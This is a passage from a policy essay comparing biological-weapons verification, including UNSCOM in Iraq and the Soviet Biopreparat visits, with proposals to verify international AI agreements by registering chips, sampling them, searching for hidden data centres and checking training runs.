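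The suspicion continued after UNSCOM left Iraq in 1998. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led its successor, told the Security Council that Iraq's latest declaration left out about 650 kg of imported medium that Iraq had acknowledged earlier. American and British leaders also cited the unexplained material when they argued that Iraq still had biological weapons. After the invasion that March, an American-led survey group searched the country and found no stocks. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its agents in 1991 or soon after but lacked the records to prove it. Without those records, a true declaration would have been hard to tell from a false one.

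### The Soviet programme and the visits to Russia

The Soviet Union helped write the Convention and then greatly expanded the work the treaty banned. From the early 1970s it built up an organisation called Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and other medical products. At its peak in the 1980s, the whole programme, including military institutes and parts of the agriculture and health ministries, employed roughly 60,000 people at dozens of sites. CSIS cites both Iraq and the Soviet Union as evidence that a state can develop biological weapons under cover of legitimate commerce.

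Western governments suspected a Soviet programme, especially after the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but nobody outside knew its scale. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed and extended Pasechnik's account. By then the programme had been running for almost two decades under the Convention, and neither satellites nor the yearly exchange of forms had revealed its extent.

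Rosenberg thinks a right to demand an inspection could have changed this. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, other states might have demanded one, and the Soviet Union would have had to violate the treaty openly to keep inspectors out. She suggests that the attention might have slowed the build-up that followed. That is possible, but years of American accusations over Sverdlovsk did not slow it, and in 1979 the Soviet Union could have expected many governments to accept its story about contaminated meat.

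Pasechnik's information led the American and British governments to confront Moscow privately, and in January 1991 a joint team spent about two weeks at four Biopreparat sites, including the one he had directed. The team knew what to look for, but its hosts kept it out of some laboratories, citing quarantine rules, and gave poor explanations for test chambers and other equipment. At one institute a staff member acknowledged work on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted him. The team found no weapons but left convinced that the programme was offensive.

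By their own account, these visitors succeeded where most of the American mock inspectors would soon fail, most likely because they arrived with a detailed allegation and an informed source. That made a refusal or an odd answer significant. On a random visit, the same refusal might have suggested only that the hosts were protecting a commercial secret. The January visits are therefore good evidence that investigations can work when they start from intelligence, but weak evidence that visits to randomly chosen sites can.

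A Soviet team that included Alibekov made a return visit to the United States in December 1991. It went to former American weapons sites and active defence laboratories. Alibekov later wrote that he saw no sign of a current weapons programme, but that Soviet officials wanted a report saying there was one. Access alone could not produce agreement, because a government that wanted to find a violation could report one after any visit.

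The Soviet Union broke up that month. In early 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the illegal programme, and in April he ordered it to end. In September the American, British and Russian governments promised in a joint statement to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, to remove ambiguities. Visits to military sites would follow on a reciprocal basis. Between late 1992 and early 1994, American and British experts visited Russian sites under this arrangement, and Russian experts visited commercial plants in the United States and Britain.

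Unlike any earlier treaty, the exchanges let Western experts enter large production plants that Biopreparat had kept ready for wartime. The experts saw that several were run down or looking for civilian work. Yeltsin's admission also settled whether the Soviet Union had violated the Convention. But Russia's declarations about its past left out much that the defectors had described, and the visitors had no agreed procedure for resolving the differences.

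The Russian visits to drug companies made matters worse. The Russian team raised suspicions about an American company's plant that stood on the site of an unused weapons factory from the Second World War. The company had never agreed to be involved in a dispute over treaty violations, and the American government had expected to be the one asking questions. This gave American companies and officials a concrete reason to dislike reciprocal visits just before the talks in Geneva began.

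The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s. Russia's main military biological institutes stayed closed to foreign inspectors. The United States has said since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

### Artificial intelligence as a verification tool

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, called the announcement unexpected and advised the parties to spend less effort on analysing the proposal's details and more on using the political opening. The United States, which had ended the protocol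 talks, was now speaking of enforcement, and that was arguably worth more to supporters of verification than the choice of technology.

Details were slow to follow. Jean Pascal Zanders, an arms control researcher, writes in The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* that he would have expected concept notes, a working paper or an official statement explaining the initiative if it were real. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, held a lunchtime event in Geneva with officials from several departments. That year's meeting of the parties sat only on that day, because Russia had blocked the adoption of the agenda. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, written after that month's negotiations, still called information about the American plans sparse.

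Others have suggested that such a system could read the yearly forms that the parties exchange, translate them, and compare them with earlier forms, scientific papers, patents, budgets and procurement notices. Georgetown Security Studies Review gives the example of a laboratory that has published regularly on a dangerous germ and suddenly stops. Software could flag the change, a human analyst would look into it, and a government could ask for an explanation under the Convention's existing consultation procedure.

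UNSCOM did much the same work by hand when it compared sales records with hospital demand. Software could make such comparisons faster and for many more countries. But UNSCOM got its figures by questioning suppliers and sending people to weigh what was left, under powers a computer system would not have. A system that used only voluntary forms and public sources could detect cheating only if the relevant purchase appeared in them.

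In 2025, 113 of the 189 parties submitted forms, but 74 of these kept theirs restricted, so only 39 parties, about one in five, made their forms public. Thirty-five parties had never submitted a form by mid-2025. A system limited to public data would provide much more information about the open countries than about the others. A missing form is weak evidence of a country's intentions. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a policy paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report that analysts blame poor reporting mostly on a lack of staff and continuity, and less on political resistance.

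Only some of the obstacles that defeated the American mock inspectors have eased since the 1990s. Many laboratories have replaced notebooks with digital systems that log samples, equipment and access to rooms, which makes scattered records easier to search. Smith and colleagues observe that this shifts the difficulty from obtaining data to interpreting them. Someone must still distinguish meaningful discrepancies from routine variation. Software that searches more records will also find more innocent mistakes, and it has few confirmed violations to learn from, because the known cases are little more than a handful of state programmes, most of them decades old.

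The nuclear inspectorate is also exploring machine learning, for instance to analyse surveillance video from the plants it monitors. The software supports inspectors who already have declared stocks to check, cameras in place and a procedure for following up anomalies. The Convention has no body to receive an alert, and its parties have not agreed how to test a model, which data it may use or how an accused state could contest the result. For these reasons Smith and colleagues, writing in March 2026, describe AI verification of the Convention as "largely conceptual" and warn that without shared standards it could amplify disagreement. A government that distrusts American intelligence, for example, is unlikely to accept the same accusation just because an American model produced it.

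A small trial might still be worthwhile. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year pilot that would use only available forms and public data and give each state a chance to reply before anyone drew conclusions. It would judge success by how many states took part, whether they found the process fair, how many questions they resolved and whether the forms became more complete. These measures suit an aid to transparency, but like the 12 trial visits, the pilot would not show how often the system missed a real programme. To learn that, the organisers would have to add invented cases to the data and count how many the system found.

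The pilot would also need a body to host it. Draft reports from the Working Group's session in December 2025 recommended a new open-ended group on compliance and verification, which might do so. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, reports that delegates made measurable progress in August on a separate mechanism for reviewing science and technology, but remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and equipment. They had five negotiating days left to finish their report.

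## Whether AI is more like biology or like fissile material

Supporters of an international agreement on AI often take nuclear inspection as their model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them discuss the IAEA as a template, usually with reservations. AI Frontiers' commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the idea's supporters. Critics reply that AI is software, which nobody can weigh. If they are right, an agency for AI would face the same difficulty the Ad Hoc Group had with germs.

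### Why AI looks like biology

The weights of the largest models can take up terabytes. Sending one terabyte over a gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, and the sender keeps the original. An inspector might apply material accountancy to a company that started the year with one file of weights, received none, shipped none and ended with one. The accounts would balance even if a thief had made a thousand copies during the year.

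Germs also multiply, but they are harder to copy than files. Cultures can mutate or die, and growing them takes training, whereas anyone can make an identical copy of a file. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) classes both digital and biological artefacts as far harder to account for than fissile material.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI chips, lists the fact that weights can be copied among the limits of the nuclear analogy, but adds that a company may notice the copying of terabytes more easily than the copying of a smaller file. This doesn't help once a developer has published the weights. In *AI and the A-bomb*, a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero observed that many models just one generation behind the best were already free to download. They added that users can cheaply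 remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data).

Methods spread as easily as files. Sastry, Heim and colleagues recount in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. They also regard skilled people as particularly hard to quantify, which was true of microbiologists too.

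Lawful and unlawful AI work can use the same equipment. Klyman and Piliero argue that a nuclear power station has no need to enrich uranium to bomb grade or to separate plutonium, so a state that does either reveals something about its intentions. The distinction is less sharp than they suggest, because some countries, including France, separate plutonium for civilian fuel. AI has no such distinction, since a system that helps a business write mass emails can also write disinformation. Daley similarly argues that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

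AI also has much wider civilian use than nuclear technology. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear plants supply less than a tenth of the world's energy. Few other businesses handle fissile material, whereas almost any business might use AI. According to Klyman and Piliero, firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. AI therefore seems close to biotechnology on Vaynman and Volpe's two variables, since its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and its use extends across the whole economy.

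*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, ranks AI as a harder case than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on all eight dimensions it compares. It rates civilian and military work as partly separable in chemistry and biology, and as inseparable in AI. This overstates the separation in biology, where a vaccine plant can serve both purposes. The paper also concludes that it would be impossible to verify an agreement that restricts military AI and leaves civilian AI alone. If an agreement put the same limit on both, inspectors would not need to tell them apart.

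AI Frontiers adds that the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. The IAEA can treat 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount that matters, which it calls a "significant quantity." AI has no equivalent, so negotiators would have to choose any numerical limit themselves.

### Why AI looks like fissile material

The opposing case starts with the physical scale of training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the process of making a model is tangible, even if the trained model may not be. It estimates that, if current trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will be 10,000 times the size of the one that produced GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Such a run would draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, and use the equivalent of tens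 of millions of H100s, the NVIDIA chips that analysts often use as a unit of computing power.

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips have four properties that make them suitable for regulation:

- Large clusters are easy to detect. By their figures, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, even before counting the cooling and networking equipment.
- Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time at once.
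- Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.
- Very few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Chips also do not occur in nature, so an undeclared hall with 10,000 AI chips cannot have a natural explanation, whereas a trace of anthrax may have come from the soil.

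AI Frontiers denies that chips are equivalent to plutonium. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced NVIDIA chips to China, and it calls the current suppliers' dominance temporary. The smuggling is a serious leak, but it also suggests that the buyers could not copy these chips or get enough of them any other way.

It is harder to say how long the dominance will last. In mid-2025 an American official said that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Huawei aims to make 600,000 of its top model in 2026, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. Demand has outgrown supply everywhere. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip production is limiting the growth of AI computing and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The supply is still narrow, but *Hardware-Level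 Governance of AI Compute* reasonably warns that controls that depend on a narrow supply must be in place before the supply widens.

For now, an agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The United States has an estimated 75 per cent and China 15 per cent, according to IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the comparison with fissile material furthest. Its stated goal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", but even it has separate security measures for model weights.

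The comparison between chips and uranium is also slightly wrong, as Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. A data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, and the trained model to the enriched uranium. Inspectors could watch chips as they can watch centrifuges, but they would lose track of a model as soon as someone copied it, whereas they can follow enriched uranium wherever it goes.

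Leaked information has done less damage in the nuclear case, because a state that obtains a bomb design still needs the material. Someone who obtains model weights skips the training run, which is the most expensive stage. In this respect, a leaked model is more like copied plutonium than a leaked bomb design. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, and they regard such releases as a significant threat to any scheme that relies on controlling chips.

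### Plutonium, pathogens, weights and chips compared

Much of the disagreement arises because the critics are mostly thinking of finished models, while the advocates are mostly thinking of chips.

| | Plutonium | Pathogens | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a small stock quickly become a large one? | No | Yes, by growth, often within days | Yes, by copying, within hours | No, a factory has to make each chip |
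| Does theft leave a gap in the accounts? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Where can a state get it? | Reactors and reprocessing plants | Nature or another laboratory | Its own training run, theft or a download | A few manufacturers, or smugglers |
| What gives it away? | Radiation | Laboratory tests, though natural germs can confuse them | Very little | Power, cooling and buildings if there are thousands, very little if there are a dozen |
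| How wide is lawful use? | Narrow | Medicine, farming and research | Most of the economy | Most of the economy |
| Does a given amount keep its meaning? | Yes, for thousands of years | No, cultures grow, change and die | The file does, but newer models overtake it | Only until faster chips or better methods arrive |
| How much does a violator need? | About 8 kg for one bomb | A small sample to start from | One copy | Thousands for a large training run, far fewer to run one copy |

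The first two rows determine whether material accountancy can work, and on both, weights resemble pathogens while chips resemble plutonium. In their lawful uses, however, chips are more like fermenters, since they are at least as widespread in civilian life and look the same whatever they are calculating. A chip is something like a fermenter that only a handful of factories can make and that a developer needs by the thousand. Daley, who compares missile silos with biotechnology, writes that the computing power behind leading AI systems "sits uneasily between the cases".

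Chips also meet a condition that munitions did not meet for biological weapons, because a developer cannot train a leading model without them and has to buy and install them before the work begins. This early warning matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons because police can recover stolen plutonium, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a file. Daley calls the detection of a forbidden training run "information, not a warning" if it comes only after someone has trained and copied the model.

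### What a copied model still needs

A copied model does nothing until it runs on chips, just as a vial of bacteria is of little use without growth medium and a vessel. UN inspectors built their case against Iraq on growth medium. Inspectors might similarly hope to control a model through its chips, even after its weights have leaked.

How far this would work depends on how many chips it takes to run a model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy takes "perhaps only a few dozen". DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, can run on even fewer. Its 671 billion weights take up about one byte each, or roughly 670 gigabytes in all. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine of them can hold the model. Two standard servers, which contain 16, are therefore enough to hold it.

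Training is far more demanding. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. They put the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times their limit. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so 16 of them working without a pause would need

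(4 × 10^24) ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or about eight years, to repeat that training. The same 16 chips could run a downloaded copy within hours. A rule that is very strict about training can thus be lenient about use. Scher and colleagues partly intend this, since they want people to keep the AI applications that already exist. But the same allowance would also cover a stolen model small enough to fit on 16 chips.

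Chips do limit wide use, because a company that serves a model to millions of people needs thousands of chips in data centres, where inspectors could find them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests controls on running models as well as on training them, including limits on who may run queries, which queries they may run, and at what scale. Such controls would make it hard to sell a stolen model openly through the large cloud companies, but would do little to stop a small group from running a copy on its own servers.

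Sastry and colleagues explain that this small group matters because the harm a model can do need not be proportional to the number of chips it runs on. The model's output may spread by itself. A computer virus written by a model, for example, needs no AI chips to spread. A limit on chips would at most delay such a group, and perhaps not by much.

AI differs from a germ culture in one way that makes it easier to control. Once released, a contagious germ multiplies in the people it infects and no longer needs anyone to supply a growth medium. A model can be copied anywhere as a file, but it can run only on suitable hardware. Sastry and colleagues mention that future models might be able to spread through hacked computers, which would weaken this advantage. Developers can also compress models to run on more ordinary hardware, so each copy may need fewer chips.

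### Rules on purpose and rules on scale

Whether AI is more like biology or like fissile material therefore depends partly on what an agreement forbids. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and an inspector counted 20,000 H100s in a data centre. At full speed the chips together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second. They would need

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 58 days, to reach the cap. If the run began 30 days ago and used no other chips, it must still be below the limit. The inspector can establish this without reading any code or asking what the model is for. Chemical inspectors reason in the same way about missing precursors.

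Now suppose the treaty instead restricted the use of AI in influence operations, as Klyman and Piliero propose for the United States and China. The inspector finds the same 20,000 chips but cannot tell from the count whether the models running on them write advertisements or propaganda. Like the general-purpose criterion, such a rule covers new techniques as soon as they appear, but it gives inspectors no quantity to check.

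Klyman and Piliero still prefer rules on behaviour, because they think governments cannot contain the technology. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet forces limited dangerous manoeuvres near each other. They even suggest that the Biological Weapons Convention may offer a feasible model for AI. But the Incidents at Sea Agreement had an advantage that the others lack, because a captain could see when a foreign warship came too close. The target of an influence campaign may not know who is behind it or whether AI was involved.

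Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Convention. They compared five international arrangements and concluded that inspection powers had greatly helped the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, while the lack of verification had undermined the Convention. The contrast is less clear in their own cases. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, and an opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, even though Iran was subject to IAEA inspections. But the inspectors then had the authority to go in and establish a violation, which nobody has under the Convention.

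Rules based on scale permit everything below the threshold, as Russia's proposed thresholds for germs would have done. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models may be dangerous even though they need little compute. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The objection is less damaging for AI than it was in Geneva, because there is no general ban on AI for a compute threshold to weaken, and a threshold would leave smaller systems to other rules.

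One agreement can contain both kinds of rule. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring from coalition authorities, which would also track chips from the factory onwards. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute, so the draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar means to police that research. The training limits resemble nuclear safeguards, while the research restrictions are closer to the biological case and go further than the Convention, whose drafters left research out of Article I.

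The more hopeful writers on verification tend to focus on large-scale AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks for rules on large-scale development and deployment. Hatz cites the researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verifying an AI treaty could become as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control, provided that inspectors focus on things they can check, such as chips, and that governments prepare the methods in advance.

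That leaves two factual questions. Can inspectors count the chips, including any that a state tries to hide, and find out how their owners use them? If they can, is the count still enough to judge what an AI system can do?

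## Whether AI chips can be counted and their use checked

Most plans for tracking AI chips build on a design from March 2023. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how governments could verify rules on large training runs even if a company or a rival state tried to cheat. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Under the proposal, an inspectorate would record every AI chip at the factory, register its owner and location, and inspect a random sample of chips. It would also search for undeclared computing sites and check what the declared ones had computed.

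No government or agency runs this procedure today. Some parts of it exist, and a few have passed small tests, but the method for checking what a cluster computed is still mostly a design.

### Registering chips and checking where they are

The count would start at the factory. According to Shavit, in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or finer, which efficient training requires. Inspectors could film the key machines around the clock and count the wafers, the silicon discs that each carry many chips. Other companies then cut up the wafers and package the chips, so every handover would need a record, and the last recorded holder would have to account for anything missing. Once a chip reached its buyer, a register would list the owner's name and the chip's identification number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip. The owner would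 have to report any resale or breakage.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, identify other places where inspectors could count chips or their components. (A GPU is the kind of processor most AI developers use.) TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need. An inspector could therefore compare a factory's reported output with the memory it used, much as UN inspectors compared Iraq's growth medium with what its hospitals needed.

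Nobody keeps such a register yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no new science. Registering the chips that companies have already sold would be harder. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable even to locate many of them, and companies have bought millions more since. The accountancy equation that nuclear inspectors use starts with an opening stock, which for chips would at first be whatever the owners declared.

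Timing a chip's replies can also help show where it is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a coded challenge and receives the correct reply four thousandths of a second later. The round trip was at most 1,200 km, so the chip is within 600 km of Singapore and cannot be in China. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's secret key and answering from a machine closer to the server.

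*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. NVIDIA's H100 already contains security hardware that could answer the challenges. Simple software checks could therefore come soon, but versions that resist determined tampering still need research.

The Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. Such a law would help the United States enforce its export controls, but it would give China no way to check American chips, and an agreement between the two countries would need checks in both directions.

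### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors would not have to see every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,000 of them for a year on a forbidden training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A chip drawn at random has a 4 per cent chance of having taken part. In Shavit's design, chips save a trace of their work about once every ten days, so a chip that took part has a 95 per cent chance of holding a trace from the past month. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8 per cent chance of finding evidence, and the chance that 60 inspections all miss it is

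0.962^60 ≈ 10 per cent.

Sixty inspections a year would catch the run nine times out of ten. The number rises steeply for smaller runs, because they use fewer chips. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at the same company, inspectors would have to check about 24,300 chips a year, nearly a quarter of the company's total. Sampling therefore suits a treaty with a high compute threshold much better than one with a low threshold.

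Shavit also estimated that a worldwide system covering ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 232,000 inspections a year to catch runs of around 10^25 FLOP. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The odds of detection hold only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a chip's trace doesn't show a violation if it dates from before the run crossed the limit. Governments could allow for this by setting the inspectors' limit at half the real one.

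At each inspection, the inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering, since most attacks on a chip's hardware damage it visibly. A company that didn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the chip to a neutral site instead. This needs no new inspection technology, but the log does not exist yet. Today an inspector could confirm that a chip was where its owner claimed, but not how it had been used.

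Sampling from a register also cannot detect chips that nobody registered. Nuclear inspectors discovered the same limitation in Iraq.

### Fifty thousand missing chips

If a country starts the year with 4 million registered AI chips, receives 1.2 million and sells or scraps 200,000, it should have 5 million. If inspectors conclude that it has 4.95 million, then 50,000 chips, or 1 per cent, are missing.

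Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a plausible figure for a large training run. Together the missing chips perform

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second,

which equals the 20,000 H100s at full speed in the earlier example. They too would therefore reach its cap of 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

Losing even 1 per cent of the chips would leave enough unaccounted for to do a training run at that cap. Scher and colleagues propose a lower cap of 10^24 FLOP, which the same chips would exceed in 14 hours. How accurately inspectors must count chips therefore depends on the cap.

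Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium. Plutonium has to be weighed, and scales always have some error, but every chip has its own number, so checking chips against a complete register shows exactly which ones are missing and who held them last. Inspectors could also detect a loss from a sample. If 1 per cent of chips were missing and inspectors asked to see 300 at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one of the missing ones. They would need a larger sample to tell whether the loss was suspicious, because some owners will have thrown broken chips away without reporting it. If that normally accounts for half a per cent of chips, a sample of 10,000 should contain about 50 missing chips, give or take 7, and 100 would be well outside that range.

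The calculation assumes that the missing chips all work and form one cluster. Some could be broken, and others could be spread across hundreds of unrelated small companies. Anyone training a large model on them would have to bring them together, or at least connect them with fast switches and cables, since 40 per cent of peak speed is unrealistic over a slow network. Companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but those are small compared with the leading models.

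The cluster would also need at least 50 megawatts of power, enough cooling to match, and people to build and run it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 contributors named in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, not including staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. These requirements make a secret training run much harder than a secret purchase. They also give inspectors and intelligence services other things to look for, though a government that owned the power station and employed the staff could hide much of the evidence.

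### How well outsiders can count today

Researchers already try to count the world's AI chips without a treaty. The database *AI Chip Owners*, from the American research institute Epoch AI, estimates who owns them, using company disclosures and industry analysts' work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its total as 20.2 million chips, but the figure is probably in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one H100 chip, because Epoch AI describes a million H100-equivalents as about 5 per cent of its total.

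Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some small companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is 5 per cent of the total, five times the proportion missing in the invented country.

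The estimate has also contained mistakes as large as that gap. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents. An inspectorate with access to sales records would surely do better, but nobody could police a limit of 10^26 FLOP with the public figures alone.

Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of them. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

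Estimates of smuggling also suggest how many chips can go untracked. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. The lowest estimate is almost six times the 50,000 chips in the example.

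Other evidence supports this, though much of it is rough. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but black-market sellers have reasons to exaggerate. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times traced $1 billion in sales in the three months after the Trump administration tightened the controls. The sales included NVIDIA's B200, a newer and faster chip than the H100.

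Comparing two countries' customs records is a crude way to track chips. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries can also classify the same shipment differently.

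There was no register of chips, so the smuggling doesn't prove that one would fail. Export controls mostly bind the seller, who may lose track of a chip after the first resale. The Chinese government may also know about smuggled chips that are hidden from the American government. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them, although it might hesitate to give American officials a list of the companies that had bought them. The smuggling does show how many chips could be missing from an agreement's opening stock if a government chose not to declare them.

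### Looking for undeclared sites

To find chips missing from the register, inspectors would have to find the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how much satellite images can help. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. Its cooling towers or large water chillers would look odd on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container, with nothing on the outside to distinguish it from other containers.

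A software classifier for satellite images gave similar results in a small test, recognising every data centre above 10 megawatts and missing all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records could help too, if the utility cooperates. AI clusters draw a steady load day and night, unlike most shops and offices. But cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the country, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often using power data to search for training runs would raise a false alarm.

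These methods would probably find the 50,000 missing chips if they were all in one ordinary data centre. If the owner spread them over 50 sites of 1,000 each, satellites would probably miss them, though connecting the sites would slow training. The owner could also build underground or disguise the site as a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be hard to hide.

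They add that if the register caught every new chip, inspectors would have to search for old ones only once, when the agreement began. Hidden chips would also become less important over time compared with the newest systems. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The declining importance of hidden chips would reassure governments whose main concern was a rival's secret lead, but it would not help with a fixed cap, which old chips could still reach.

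### Checking what a cluster computed

An inspector who knows where all the chips are still has to find out what they are doing. In Shavit's design, each chip's built-in software would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model weights in its memory. The chip would keep only a hash of the copy, a short code that anyone with the same data can recompute but that can't be turned back into the data. The company would store the copies and a transcript of the training run, which would include the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

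Later, the inspectors would choose a few short stretches of the transcript and have them rerun on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides had checked and that had no connection to the outside world. If the results matched the recorded weights, the transcript would probably be genuine, and software on the same cluster could check it against the treaty's rules. The inspectors would never see the data or the model.

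Researchers have tested the basic method, called proof-of-learning, and found ways to fool it. Two runs of the same training never match exactly, because of small variations in the hardware, so the check has to accept small differences, which a cheat may be able to exploit. A government could also spend far more on faking a transcript than a company that wanted to claim someone else's model. Shavit leaves a secure version to future research. His design also exempts some chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, because inspectors have no reliable way to tell that work from AI training.

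Since no check is secure on its own, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, proposes combining six layers of checks. Security features inside the chips would record their work. Separate devices would tap the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the power they drew, so that inspectors could compare both with what the company had declared. Whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff would provide the other three layers. A cheat would then have to defeat all six. However, each layer needs a way to find hidden clusters as well as check the known ones, or the cheat will exploit the gap.

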